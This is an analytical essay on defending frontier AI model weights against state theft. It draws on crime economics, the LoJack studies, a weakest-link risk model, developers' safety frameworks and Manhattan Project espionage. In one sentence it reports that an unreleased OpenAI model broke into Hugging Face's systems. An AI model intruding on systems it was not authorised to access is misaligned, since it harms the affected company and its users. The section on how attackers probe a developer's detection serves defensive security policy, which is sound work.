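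*Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) compares visible and hidden precautions for a large number of identical households. Iron bars on the windows are visible to a thief outside, while a safe is hidden until he gets in. Let *x* be a household's spending on precautions, *s*(*x*) the amount a thief takes once inside, and *p* the chance that one gets in. The household wants to minimise its total expected cost, *p* × *s*(*x*) + *x*.

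A safe does not change *p*, because thieves don't know which houses have one. Its owner gains only by losing less in a burglary, which Shavell calls the theft reduction effect. Window bars also benefit their owner by sending thieves to other houses. Shavell calls this displacement "diversion". If all households chose their precautions together, none could expect to divert thieves to a neighbour with the same bars. But burglary would pay less everywhere, so thieves would do less of it, which Shavell calls the deterrence effect.

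A household that buys a safe ignores deterrence, because one safe among thousands barely changes what burglary pays. Households therefore always buy fewer hidden precautions than they would agree on as a group. They may buy too many or too few visible precautions, depending on whether diversion is stronger than deterrence. They buy too many window bars if each owner expects bars to send nearly every thief elsewhere, but bars on every house would only halve the number of burglaries. They may buy too few if thieves see precautions poorly, because diversion is then weak.

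In *Individual protection against property crime*, Hotte and Van Ypersele (2008) find that visible protection always harms other owners. They add in their working paper that hidden protection discourages thieves in general but does not discourage them from robbing its owner in particular.

Shavell's account of what is best for society fits the theft of AI models badly because it leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to outsiders. It treats theft as a transfer from owner to thief and counts only the cost of precautions and the thieves' effort as waste. There are also far fewer frontier developers than households in his analysis. One of five equally attractive developers would get about a fifth of the benefit from any general fall in attacks, so it has more reason to buy hidden protection than one household among thousands does.

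### Trackers that thieves could not see

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. It went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 American markets by the end of 1994. Cars carried no sign of it, so a thief could not tell which ones had it.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, used the gradual spread of LoJack car trackers to measure how much one owner's hidden protection helps others. According to *Lojack*, a set of university teaching slides on the study, the study covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and included data on local economies, policing and the age of the population. Only about 2% of cars had a tracker five years after LoJack arrived in a city.

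Car theft nevertheless fell sharply in central cities, and by less in the rest of each state. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives falls of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. Ayres and Levitt estimated that three trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year. Less than 10% of the total benefit went to the tracker's owner and their insurer, and nearly all the rest went to other car owners. In high-crime areas, one more tracker was worth up to 15 times what it cost, which means that people bought far too few.

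Some of the fall in those cities probably had other causes. Crime was changing quickly in that period, and the cities with LoJack were larger and already had more car theft. But other crimes did not change noticeably when LoJack arrived, which makes a general fall in crime a less likely explanation.

A small number of trackers could have such a large effect because professional thieves steal many cars. If 3% of cars have a tracker, a thief who takes 50 a year has a 78% chance of taking at least one with a tracker, and one who takes 100 has a 95% chance. A single tracker can lead the police to a criminal business. In Los Angeles, trackers helped police break up 53 workshops that dismantled stolen cars for parts.

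A state attacks far fewer targets than a car thief does. If one of five developers has excellent hidden detection, a state that attacks one at random has a 20% chance of running into it, while a state that attacks all five is certain to. State hackers also lose less than car thieves when they are discovered, because they usually work beyond the reach of the victim's police. They lose their access and perhaps some of their tools. Hidden detection should therefore deter a state less than LoJack deterred thieves, unless governments make the consequences of discovery more severe.

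### Trackers that thieves knew about

In Mexico, Ford had the exclusive right to install LoJack in new cars and advertised which models carried it. The programme began in one state in 2001, spread to three more in 2002 and eventually covered nine models. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare theft rates for each group of cars before and after the programme started, allowing for the number of cars on the road, their age and local trends. He did not use neighbouring states as the main comparison, because thieves might have moved there.

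| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Ford models with trackers, in the four states | 247 | −119 (−48%) |
| The same models, in other states | 42 | +22 (+52%) |
| Other models, in the four states | 3,873 | −298, too uncertain to tell from zero |
| Other models, in other states | 824 | +42, too uncertain to tell from zero |

About 18% of the thefts that the programme prevented moved to the same models elsewhere. The clearest increase, 156%, was in the states closest to the programme. An earlier version of the study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

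The 18% may also be too low. The margin of error for thefts of other models in the four states runs from a fall of about 760 to a rise of about 165. A rise of that size would have cancelled the programme's whole gain, although the best estimate is a fall.

Thieves seem to have wanted parts for particular car models, so they looked for the same cars in other states. A government that wants one developer's model would similarly look for another copy of the same weights, perhaps at a company that hosts the model, before it turned to a rival developer.

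After the first year, owners had to pay to keep the tracking service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't tell which owners had stopped paying. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and still 44% lower in the second. Either thieves did not know about the fee, or a 60% chance that a car's tracker worked deterred them almost as much as knowing that it did.

Protection that thieves know about can still reduce theft overall if it covers enough targets. From 1998 all new cars sold in the European Union had to have an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that this halved the risk of car theft in the Netherlands, after counting thefts that moved to unprotected cars. Partial coverage worked less well in the United States. Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, describe how theft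 shifted from new, marked cars to older, unmarked ones after a rule made manufacturers stamp identification numbers on the parts of car models that thieves favoured.

### What a state can learn about a developer

Some of developers' security measures are visible, like window bars, because a state can read about them on a website. Others are hidden, like LoJack car trackers, and a state can discover them only by breaking in or recruiting an employee.

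| Measure | What a state could learn from outside | What it could learn from a probe or an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Promises, and which abilities trigger stricter protection | Whether staff keep the promises |
| Certificate from an auditor | Which standard the company met, and when | Which systems the audit left out |
| Job advertisements | Some of the security team's tools and missing skills | Whether the company filled the gaps |
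| Staff monitoring | General rules, from former employees | Which actions raise an alarm |
| Internal detection | Very little | How soon the company reacts to an intruder |
| Decoy weight files | Nothing | That they exist, and perhaps which files are real |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the frameworks cover the security of model weights. These documents can reveal a target's value as well as its defences, because many of them require stricter protection for models with more dangerous abilities. A company that announces stricter protection under such a framework also reveals that its model has crossed a threshold. *Hide or Show?* (2018) studies a related problem, in which thieves don't know what a property is worth and its owner decides whether to let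 them see the defences.

Companies have a reason to advertise security measures that would otherwise stay hidden. Shavell gives the example of a car owner who puts a sticker on the window to show that the car has an alarm. The sticker works only if owners without alarms can't get the same sticker. Security certificates have the same weakness, because attackers and regulators learn nothing from a certificate that any company can buy. If certificates are reliable, a developer may prefer to spend on the measures they cover, even when hidden detection would do more for the public.

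Skilled attackers also test defences before they commit. Suppose a state thinks a developer is equally likely to have strong detection, which expels half of all intruders, or weak detection, which expels a tenth. If the state makes three small intrusions and the developer expels none of them, the state's estimate of the chance that detection is strong should fall from 50% to about 15%. A developer can undermine this test by quietly watching an intruder for a while before expelling it, but it then risks letting the intruder reach something valuable. The attacker benefits from more time, because a spy who goes unnoticed for months can study a company's alarms from inside.

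Protection can therefore be more or less hidden, and the amount of displacement varies with it. In another invented example, an attack would succeed 40% of the time against developer A and 50% against developer B. The state attacks whichever looks weaker, but its estimates contain random errors. The table shows what happens when A halves an attack's chance of success to 20%, depending on the typical size of those errors.

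| Typical error in each estimate | A's risk of theft | B's risk of theft | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays at 0% | Stays at 50% | Stays at 50% |
| 10 percentage points | From 10% to under 1% | From 38% to 49% | From 48% to 49% |
| 40 percentage points | From 17% to 6% | From 29% to 35% | From 46% to 41% |
| State cannot compare them at all | From 20% to 10% | Stays at 25% | From 45% to 35% |

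In the second row, A's improvement slightly raises the chance of a theft. The state used to attack A by mistake sometimes, and the wider security gap between the two companies makes that mistake rare. A's spending helps everyone more when the state can see less.

### Publishing security practices or reporting them in confidence

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. Publication lets regulators, customers and journalists compare a company's promises with what it does. It also lets rivals see one another's choices, which helped groups in laboratory experiments coordinate. A company that fears being exposed as the weakest has a reason to spend more on security, which is useful if developers would otherwise spend too little.

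Publishing security information may show a state where to attack. General promises probably add little to what a well-funded state operation can find out for itself. They may help criminals more, because criminals can do less research of their own. Detailed results, such as those from running the same break-in test at every developer, are riskier because they would show a state which one is weakest.

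Confidential reporting keeps those results from attackers, but outsiders then have to trust the government or auditor to act on them, and developers don't learn whether their rivals are keeping up. The reports would also need strong protection, because attackers would want a file describing every developer's weak points.

Whether to name weak developers depends on how long their repairs would take and how long secrecy would delay them. Suppose attacks would succeed half the time against two of five developers and a quarter of the time against the other three. If nobody names the weak ones and the state picks a target at random, its chance of success is 35%. If a regulator names them, the state attacks one of them and its chance is 50% until they repair their defences, then 25%. Naming them adds 15 percentage points of risk during the repairs, then removes 10 for as long as the companies would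 otherwise have delayed them. If repairs take four months, naming is better when secrecy would have delayed them by more than six months. If the state can find the weak developers by probing, secrecy has no advantage.

A regulator that can order repairs in confidence, and enforce a deadline, does better than either. It could publish the names once the repairs are finished. In the meantime it could announce how many developers meet the standard without saying which, leaving attackers in the position of car thieves in Boston, who knew that some cars had trackers but not which ones. Publishing only that a company passed also helps attackers less than publishing its score, because they can't rank the companies that passed.

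Ro Khanna's letters to five AI companies raise the same problem. Congress could publish, after a delay, the number of attempted thefts at each company without helping attackers much, but full descriptions of the defences would be safer in a closed briefing.

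## What is one developer's own security spending worth?

How much one developer's defences reduce the risk that a state obtains at least one frontier model depends on its rivals. The record of state espionage suggests that an agency with enough teams will attack every developer that interests it, which makes this reduction fairly simple to estimate.

### The value of acting alone

Suppose a state tries to rob every developer once, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Let *p* be the chance of a theft from developer A, and let *Q* be the chance that the attempts on all of A's rivals fail. The state ends up with nothing only if it fails everywhere, so the chance of at least one theft is

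1 − (1 − *p*)*Q*.

If A cuts its own risk from *p* to *p*′, the chance of at least one theft falls by

(*p* − *p*′)*Q*.

This is A's own risk reduction multiplied by the chance that every other attempt fails.

If attempts on rivals B and C succeed with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, then *Q*, the chance that both fail, is 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. If A cuts its own risk from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of a theft somewhere falls from 94% to 89.2%. If B and C are at 0.1 each, *Q* is 0.81, and the same improvement by A cuts the chance of a theft from 59.5% to 27.1%. A's improvement is worth almost seven times as much to the public when its rivals are well protected.

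Even the smaller figure can justify a lot of spending. Suppose a theft costs A $500 million, and a thief who steals any one of the three models does $10 billion of harm to outsiders, with no further harm from stealing a second. A's improvement saves A $200 million on average, whatever its rivals do. It saves outsiders an average of $480 million if the rivals' security is weak and $3.24 billion if it is strong.

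The three companies could also improve one after another.

| Step | Chance of at least one theft | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has improved | 94.0% | |
| A cuts its risk from 50% to 10% | 89.2% | 4.8 points |
| B then cuts its risk from 60% to 10% | 75.7% | 13.5 points |
| C then cuts its risk from 70% to 10% | 27.1% | 48.6 points |

If only one company had improved, the fall would have been 4.8, 7.5 or 12 points, depending on the company. Those separate falls add up to 24.3 points, compared with 66.9 when all three improve. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own effort would do little, even though the joint effort would do a great deal.

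### When one break-in makes another more likely

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is not true when developers share suppliers or software. Suppose the state has a 20% chance of getting into all three companies through a shared contractor. A's own defences then matter only in the other 80% of cases. If A's rivals are well protected, A's improvement lowers the chance of a theft by 25.9 percentage points instead of 32.4. Nothing the companies do to their own systems can bring the total chance below 20%.

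When developers share a security flaw, one developer's own repairs may do nothing for the public. Suppose all three companies use the same remote-login product, and one flaw in it is the only source of each company's 50% risk of theft. The state then gets into all of them or none, so the chance of a theft is 50%, compared with 87.5% if the attempts were independent. If A replaces the product, A is safe but the chance of a theft stays at 50%. If the manufacturer repairs the flaw for every customer, the chance falls to zero. A developer that finds such a flaw therefore does far more good by reporting it than by protecting only itself.

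The state's skill affects every attempt, so the attempts also tend to succeed or fail together, even where the companies share nothing. An excellent team will probably get through at several companies and a poor one at none. In all these cases, the value of A's spending depends on how often its new defences stop a theft that would otherwise have succeeded and everyone else's defences also hold.

### When acting alone pays more

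Rivals' weaknesses matter less when one developer is well ahead. Suppose A's stolen model would do $10 billion of harm, B's and C's would do only $4 billion each, and a thief who has several uses the most harmful. With B and C at their original risks of 60% and 70%, A's improvement now saves outsiders about $2.6 billion instead of $480 million. A developer can find itself in this position at short notice. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. If no rival had a comparable model at the time, a state could have stolen that ability only from OpenAI.

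Security can also delay a theft that is likely to happen eventually. Suppose thefts happen at random, at average monthly rates of 0.05 from A, 0.02 from B and 0.03 from C. The average wait for the first theft is one divided by the total rate, or 10 months. If A cuts its rate to 0.01, the average wait rises to about 17 months. Free models have recently caught up with the best closed ones in about four months, so a seven-month delay could last longer than a released model's lead. If B and C had rates of 0.10 each, the same cut by A would extend the average wait only from four months to just under five.

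Sabotage differs from theft because a state that wants to corrupt A's model or shut down A's data centre gains nothing by breaking into B. B's weak security therefore does not reduce the value of A's defences against sabotage, and many of those defences also guard against theft.

A developer can multiply the value of its security work by sharing some of it. If A published its security tools, and B and C used them to cut their risks to 40% and 50%, the chance of a theft would be 73%, compared with 89.2% if A kept the tools to itself.

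A developer that acts alone can also prove that a standard is achievable. Regulators hesitate to demand protection that nobody has built, and companies can claim it would cost too much. That claim is harder to defend once a competitor has reached SL4, stayed in business and let outsiders verify its security. A very rich competitor's success is weaker evidence that a small company could afford the same.

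### Is strong protection worth attempting?

All of this assumes that a developer can reduce its risk by a worthwhile amount. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, defends that assumption in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He uses "security doomer" half-jokingly for people who think that companies can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He agrees with them on a good deal, including that information security is very hard and that algorithmic secrets are probably too costly to protect.

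Brundage thinks weights are different because they are large and almost nobody needs direct access to them. Even a company's own researchers can mostly work by sending requests to a model. A data centre could therefore put strict limits on the channels that carry requests and answers, and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights. If it allowed no more than 10 gigabytes of unchecked data out each day, a two-terabyte file would take 200 days to leave. As a precedent, he cites the secret keys that underpin secure websites. Some would be worth billions to a thief, and billions of people rely on them every day, yet their owners routinely keep them safe.

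One weakness of the comparison is that a key is tiny and can stay inside one special device, whereas a developer has to load its weights onto every group of chips that serves customers. The closest technology to such a device is confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is using it. Brundage accepts that it does not yet work for models of this size and needs much more testing. He argues that weight protection is a solvable engineering problem, but doesn't claim that anyone has solved it.

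He also acknowledges drawbacks to acting alone. The main one is delay, because fewer people can work on the model and each of them sees less of the project. Staff may leave for a less strict competitor. A company might also never suffer for its poor security, if a theft stays secret and the damage falls on users and the country. He thinks no company could accept measures that halved its speed. Much smaller delays matter too when the leaders are this close. At the recent pace of gains on Epoch's index, a 10% slowdown would reduce a company's gain over a year by 1.4 points, more than the 0.8 that separated Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026.

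The political scientist Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, is more pessimistic about companies acting alone. He argues that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve within months, and that asking companies to defend themselves against a determined state is "a recipe for failure". He relies heavily on a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described ways to paralyse a data centre for under $20,000. The low cost of sabotaging a building is poor evidence of how easily a thief could copy the weights inside it. Arnold's concern about time is harder to answer, because a company can't speed up construction much by spending more.

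Arnold and Brundage disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Neither thinks a company can hold off the strongest states on its own budget, and both want the government to share the cost. Arnold would protect the most dangerous models like military secrets, along with the methods and people behind them. Brundage would concentrate on the weights because he thinks that is the part companies can afford to protect.

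### How companies have written rivals into their policies

Several developers now use a version of the weakest-link argument in their safety policies to explain why their security might depend on other companies' security.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) said that the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind dropped the clause seven months later in version 3.0 (2025) and did not restore it in version 3.1 (2026). Both later versions keep the weaker statement that the measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations did something similar.

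But comparisons with rivals reappeared elsewhere in the framework. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind can accept a model's security as adequate even if it falls short of the recommended level, for example if it matches or exceeds the security other companies apply to similar models. The grounds for adjusting the recommended levels have also changed. In February 2025, one example was a model no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe harm. In April 2026, the comparison was with publicly available models that have weaker security, because protecting one's own model better then has limited benefit.

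The formula only partly supports that reasoning. If anyone can download a comparable model, *Q* is zero and protecting one's own weights does nothing to keep the ability from a state. If the comparable model is merely easier to steal, *Q* is low but above zero, which left a benefit of $480 million in the earlier example.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework raises the standard for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks from RAND's SL2 to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google DeepMind says that states might want a model with strong hacking ability, but that even higher security would probably hold back innovation too much. It recommends SL4 only for models that can fully automate its AI research teams, and says the whole field must adopt that level. The company still judges for itself whether it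 has done enough, as frontierrisk points out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and provide evidence that they were. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

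Anthropic's policy changed the most. The company had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, pausing if necessary. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaces that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

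The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that greatly accelerate research, it recommends that developers be able to withstand attacks by even top-tier states, which would probably take about SL4. Anthropic's own plan for such models promises ambitious security research and detailed monitoring of its development work, but no particular security level. The company has also committed to following the industry-wide recommendations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some of those recommendations used to be promises Anthropic made on its own.

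| Policy | What rivals' behaviour can change | What holds regardless of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether the company adopts its own protocols | No stated minimum |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Whether security below the recommended level is acceptable | The company must judge its security adequate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether the company may lower its safeguards | It must announce the change and stay above the rival |
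| Anthropic, February 2026 | Whether the company follows its industry-wide recommendations | Existing protections, security research and published risk reports |

### Do conditions encourage matching or excuse delay?

Promising to improve security if rivals do the same can be a good way to get them to act. If A improves alone in the earlier example, the public gains 4.8 points. If B and C have promised to follow, A's decision brings the full gain of 66.9 points. Such a promise also protects A from paying for security that its rivals' weaknesses make nearly useless.

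The promise works only if each company can tell what the others have done, and they mostly can't. Suppose Anthropic thinks each of four rivals is 80% likely to be meeting a standard, independently of the others. It can then be only 41% sure that all four are. A commitment that takes effect only once each company is confident that the others comply may therefore never take effect, even if all of them would be willing to keep it.

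Google DeepMind's matching test has a different problem because it compares companies only with each other. If three companies each face an independent 50% risk of theft, all three pass, even though the chance of at least one theft is 87.5%. They would also pass at 10% each. Staying at the higher risk is the same coordination failure seen in the laboratory games, and the test does nothing to move companies to the lower one.

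OpenAI's clause only allows a company to lower its security. A company that uses it fully ends up slightly more secure than its least careful rival, which is where a self-interested player in a weakest-target game wants to be. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the three companies each start with a 10% chance of theft and relax their security in the opposite order from the table. C's decision raises the chance of at least one theft by 48.6 points, B's by 13.5 and A's by only 4.8, so A can argue that it is hardly adding to the overall risk.

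The requirement to confirm what the rival has done may be the stronger check, at least for theft. OpenAI could test whether a rival's released model refuses dangerous requests, but it would struggle to confirm that the rival's weight security is lax, which makes it hard to use the clause honestly to weaken its own. Because OpenAI must announce any change, critics would also know when it had used the clause.

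Of the three approaches, Anthropic's is the best suited to encouraging others, because it adds protection when rivals behave well and keeps a minimum even when they don't. But that minimum is now lower than the company's old promise, so the public is better off only if the conditional protections take effect or if the old promise would have failed under pressure, as Anthropic evidently expected it might.

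Delay is the greatest danger for protections that take years to build. Suppose SL4 takes three years, and rivals agree to it one year before a model arrives that needs it. A company that waited for the agreement would be two years late, even if it had sincerely promised to match its rivals. Restrictions on staff, by contrast, can be tightened within weeks. Brundage imagines a system in which a developer can trade convenience for security as a model becomes more sensitive. A developer could build such a system without waiting for anyone, and adjust only its strictness in response to rivals.

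## What did Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project show about weak partners?

During the Second World War, the United States, Britain and Canada pooled their research on the atomic bomb, and each country vouched for its own scientists. They tried to hide the work from the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany, but Soviet intelligence learned most of the important secrets. If the weakest-link argument applies, those secrets should have leaked mainly through whichever partner checked its people least carefully.

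### Who checked whom

Britain began its bomb programme, code-named Tube Alloys, before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, British scientists joined American teams in New York and at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Others worked with Canadians in Montreal on nuclear reactors, which turn uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb.

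The agreement set no rules for how the partners should clear people for secret work. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report to the US Congress, the Americans accepted Britain's written assurances without asking for the evidence behind them, because Britain was a sovereign country. Groves told a senator in 1946 that looking behind British approval was neither practicable nor customary. A spy whom Britain had cleared could therefore work in an American laboratory without any American check on his past.

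### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. Britain interned him as an enemy alien in 1940 and released him the next year. The physicist Rudolf Peierls then hired him for bomb research. British officials knew that the Gestapo had named him as a communist, but they could not check the claim.

*What did you do to them Klaus?* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) uses the files of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, to trace how Britain handled Fuchs. He got his clearance despite MI5's concerns, with Peierls vouching for him. Officials also cleared many other scientists with communist sympathies whom they would have rejected in peacetime, because winning the war came first. When Fuchs was due to leave for the United States, one MI5 officer reasoned that he would be safer there because he would find it harder to meet communists. The British told the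 Americans little about his background.

Fuchs was already a spy. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his first offer to the Russians to late 1941, after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. The table outlines his career, based mostly on the Joint Committee's reconstruction.

| Period | Where he worked | What he could learn | Contact with Soviet intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–1943 | Birmingham, England | Theory of gaseous diffusion, a way to extract the kind of uranium that bombs need | Every two or three months from 1942 |
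| December 1943 to August 1944 | New York | Design of the American diffusion plant | Somewhat less often |
| August 1944 to June 1946 | Los Alamos | Design of the first bombs, plans for better ones and early ideas about the hydrogen bomb | One meeting in Boston in February 1945, then two or three in Santa Fe |
| 1946–1949 | Harwell, the British research centre | Britain's own atomic work | Intermittent |

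J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos during the war, wrote that the British mission had complete access to the laboratory's information and reports. The Americans told people only what their jobs required, to limit the damage any one person could do, but British theorists worked on every part of the problem. An American colleague judged that by the end of 1943 Fuchs knew as much about the whole project as its most senior American members.

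British clearance had thus let a spy into the most secret American laboratory. But the Joint Committee noted that Fuchs's knowledge of bomb materials was mainly about uranium, which left a gap in what he could tell the Russians about the reactors that make plutonium.

### Alan Nunn May

Nunn May, a British physicist and secret communist, joined the Montreal laboratory in 1943 with British clearance. He visited the Manhattan Project's reactor laboratory in Chicago three times in 1944. Groves refused to approve a fourth visit the next spring because, although he did not suspect Nunn May, he thought the physicist had already learned too much about the latest work.

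In 1945 Nunn May gave Soviet officers a written report on atomic research and tiny samples of two kinds of uranium. An officer flew to Moscow with the samples. Nunn May's spying came to light after Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected that autumn with papers that exposed a spy ring. Nunn May confessed in February 1946.

A Canadian royal commission investigated the ring and concluded that nobody in Canada could have revealed how to build an atomic bomb, because nobody there knew. Information did leak from the Montreal laboratory, but the most damaging things its staff could pass on were reactor research and what they had learned on their visits. The damage from a partner with weak vetting therefore depended on how much the Americans let its people see. They had restricted Nunn May's access but hardly restricted Fuchs's.

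### The spies whom the Americans cleared

At least three other spies worked at Los Alamos, all of them Americans whom the Army itself had cleared. Theodore Hall, a young physicist and communist, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in November 1944 and described the implosion method, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, made moulds for those explosives. He had joined the Young Communist League at 16, and his wife and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, drew him into spying. The public learned about the third, Army technician Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (Gibson, 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*).

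American checks were weak for some of the same reasons as British ones. The Army had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly, and it put much of its effort into keeping out German, Italian and Japanese agents. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which knew more about American communists, was not responsible for vetting project staff. Groves could also overrule his own officers. He kept Oppenheimer as director although, by his account in the *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, they had reported that they "could not and would not clear" him.

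Britain may still have been the weaker link. Its mission at Los Alamos had one known spy, Fuchs, among only about two dozen members, compared with three among thousands of American staff, though a single case is too few to establish a meaningful rate. Fuchs also did far more harm than the others, mainly because of his job. Los Alamos National Laboratory calls him by far the most damaging of its wartime spies and notes that Seborer had only a limited view of the project.

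Without Fuchs, Soviet intelligence would still have had Hall's account of implosion, though it was less detailed. Stricter British vetting would therefore have reduced the loss at Los Alamos without stopping it. When several checkpoints share a blind spot, strengthening the worst one helps less than ranking the partners by security would lead one to expect.

### Did Moscow look for the weakest partner?

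*Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, describes most of the spies as volunteers who acted out of political belief. Fuchs and Hall both approached the Russians. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never found out who he was.

Moscow also recruited spies. It pressed its officers in the United States to find sources inside the project, and told its officers in Ottawa to contact Nunn May, whom it already knew to be a communist. These efforts targeted both well-guarded and lax sites. In 1943 the Americans detected approaches to physicists at Berkeley, and in early 1944 the FBI learned of several suspected informers in Chicago, whom the project dismissed at once.

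In one episode in the Ottawa papers, tight controls may have deterred a Soviet officer. A source at Canada's National Research Council offered to seek a transfer to uranium work, but warned that the project chose its staff carefully and watched them closely. The officer recommended leaving him where he was. However, the note gives no reason, and the man was already giving the Soviets other military research.

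Nothing suggests that failures at Berkeley and Chicago pushed Soviet intelligence towards the British. Fuchs had been reporting since before the Manhattan Project began to recruit in earnest, and Hall came forward later at an American site. Soviet intelligence seems instead to have tried everywhere and accepted whatever help it was offered, though no one can properly test for displacement because there is no full count of Soviet attempts.

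According to the Joint Committee, a successful spy needed scientific training, access to critical information and a willingness to betray his country. Its explanation did not mention lax security. Careless vetting still mattered because it let people willing to spy into jobs with access, wherever they applied. A partner with poor checks can therefore leak badly even if no foreign agency has targeted it.

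### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. OSTI describes the device as virtually identical in design to the American one. Gibbs's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *British and American counter-intelligence and the atom spies, 1941-1950*, concludes that the spies let Soviet scientists copy American technology. Estimates of the time this saved vary widely.

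| Source of the estimate | Time saved | Whose spying it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer and Groves | About a year | Fuchs alone |
| William Laurence, science reporter at the New York Times | At least 3 years, possibly 10 | Fuchs alone |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months | Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo |
| Gibbs | At least a year | The atom spies together |
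| OSTI | At least 12 to 18 months | Soviet espionage as a whole |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different people. The Joint Committee included Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist from the Canadian project who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, although it could not establish that he had spied before he left. It did not include Hall or Seborer. Adding them has not raised later estimates much, perhaps because Hall mostly confirmed what Fuchs had already supplied.

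Laurence was expressing a personal conviction, soon after learning that a man he had seen at Los Alamos was a spy. The Joint Committee instead asked how far ahead the American project would have been if it had known early in the war what the Russians knew by the end of 1945. That comparison assumes American conditions, but the Soviet Union had less uranium and had suffered a devastating invasion.

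The first Soviet bomb also needed plutonium, and the country's first production reactor started only in June 1948, so even a perfect stolen design would have had to wait. Fuchs also had detailed knowledge of gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, which one of the American plant's designers thought would save the Russians years. It could have done little to speed up a plutonium test, though it could help with later bombs. Information about reactors may have mattered more for the test date than the little attention it gets in spy stories suggests. The Russians could also read the US government's official account of the project, published in August 1945, which described in general terms the methods that had worked.

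The best-supported estimate is therefore that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. That is a large gain, but the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb in the early 1950s even without spies.

### Cutting off the partners

Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act in December 1945, before the public knew about the Canadian spy ring. The news broke while the Senate was considering the bill, and in March 1946 a colleague read Groves's letter about Nunn May aloud in the chamber. President Truman signed the Act that August. It moved atomic work from the Army to a civilian commission, gave the FBI the job of investigating staff, and barred the sharing of almost all secret atomic information with other countries, including Britain and Canada. The spy case strengthened support for secrecy, but many in Congress also wanted to keep an American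 monopoly, so weak vetting was only part of the reason for the ban.

Excluding the partners had drawbacks. The Joint Committee reported that American scientists almost unanimously thought the project would have taken much longer without British and Canadian help. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, called British collaboration there "absolutely essential", according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Groves maintained that the United States would have built the bomb anyway. After the Act, Britain spent money and years on problems that the Americans had already solved, and tested its own bomb in 1952. Full cooperation did not return until 1958.

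The ban also came too late to protect secrets that had already leaked. Fuchs went on passing secrets from Harwell, where Britain was doing its own atomic research. In November 1947 he returned to Washington, with American clearance, for a conference on which wartime atomic information the three countries should keep secret. MI5 had reviewed his record and watched him for several months earlier that year, but found nothing because he had temporarily broken off contact with the Russians.

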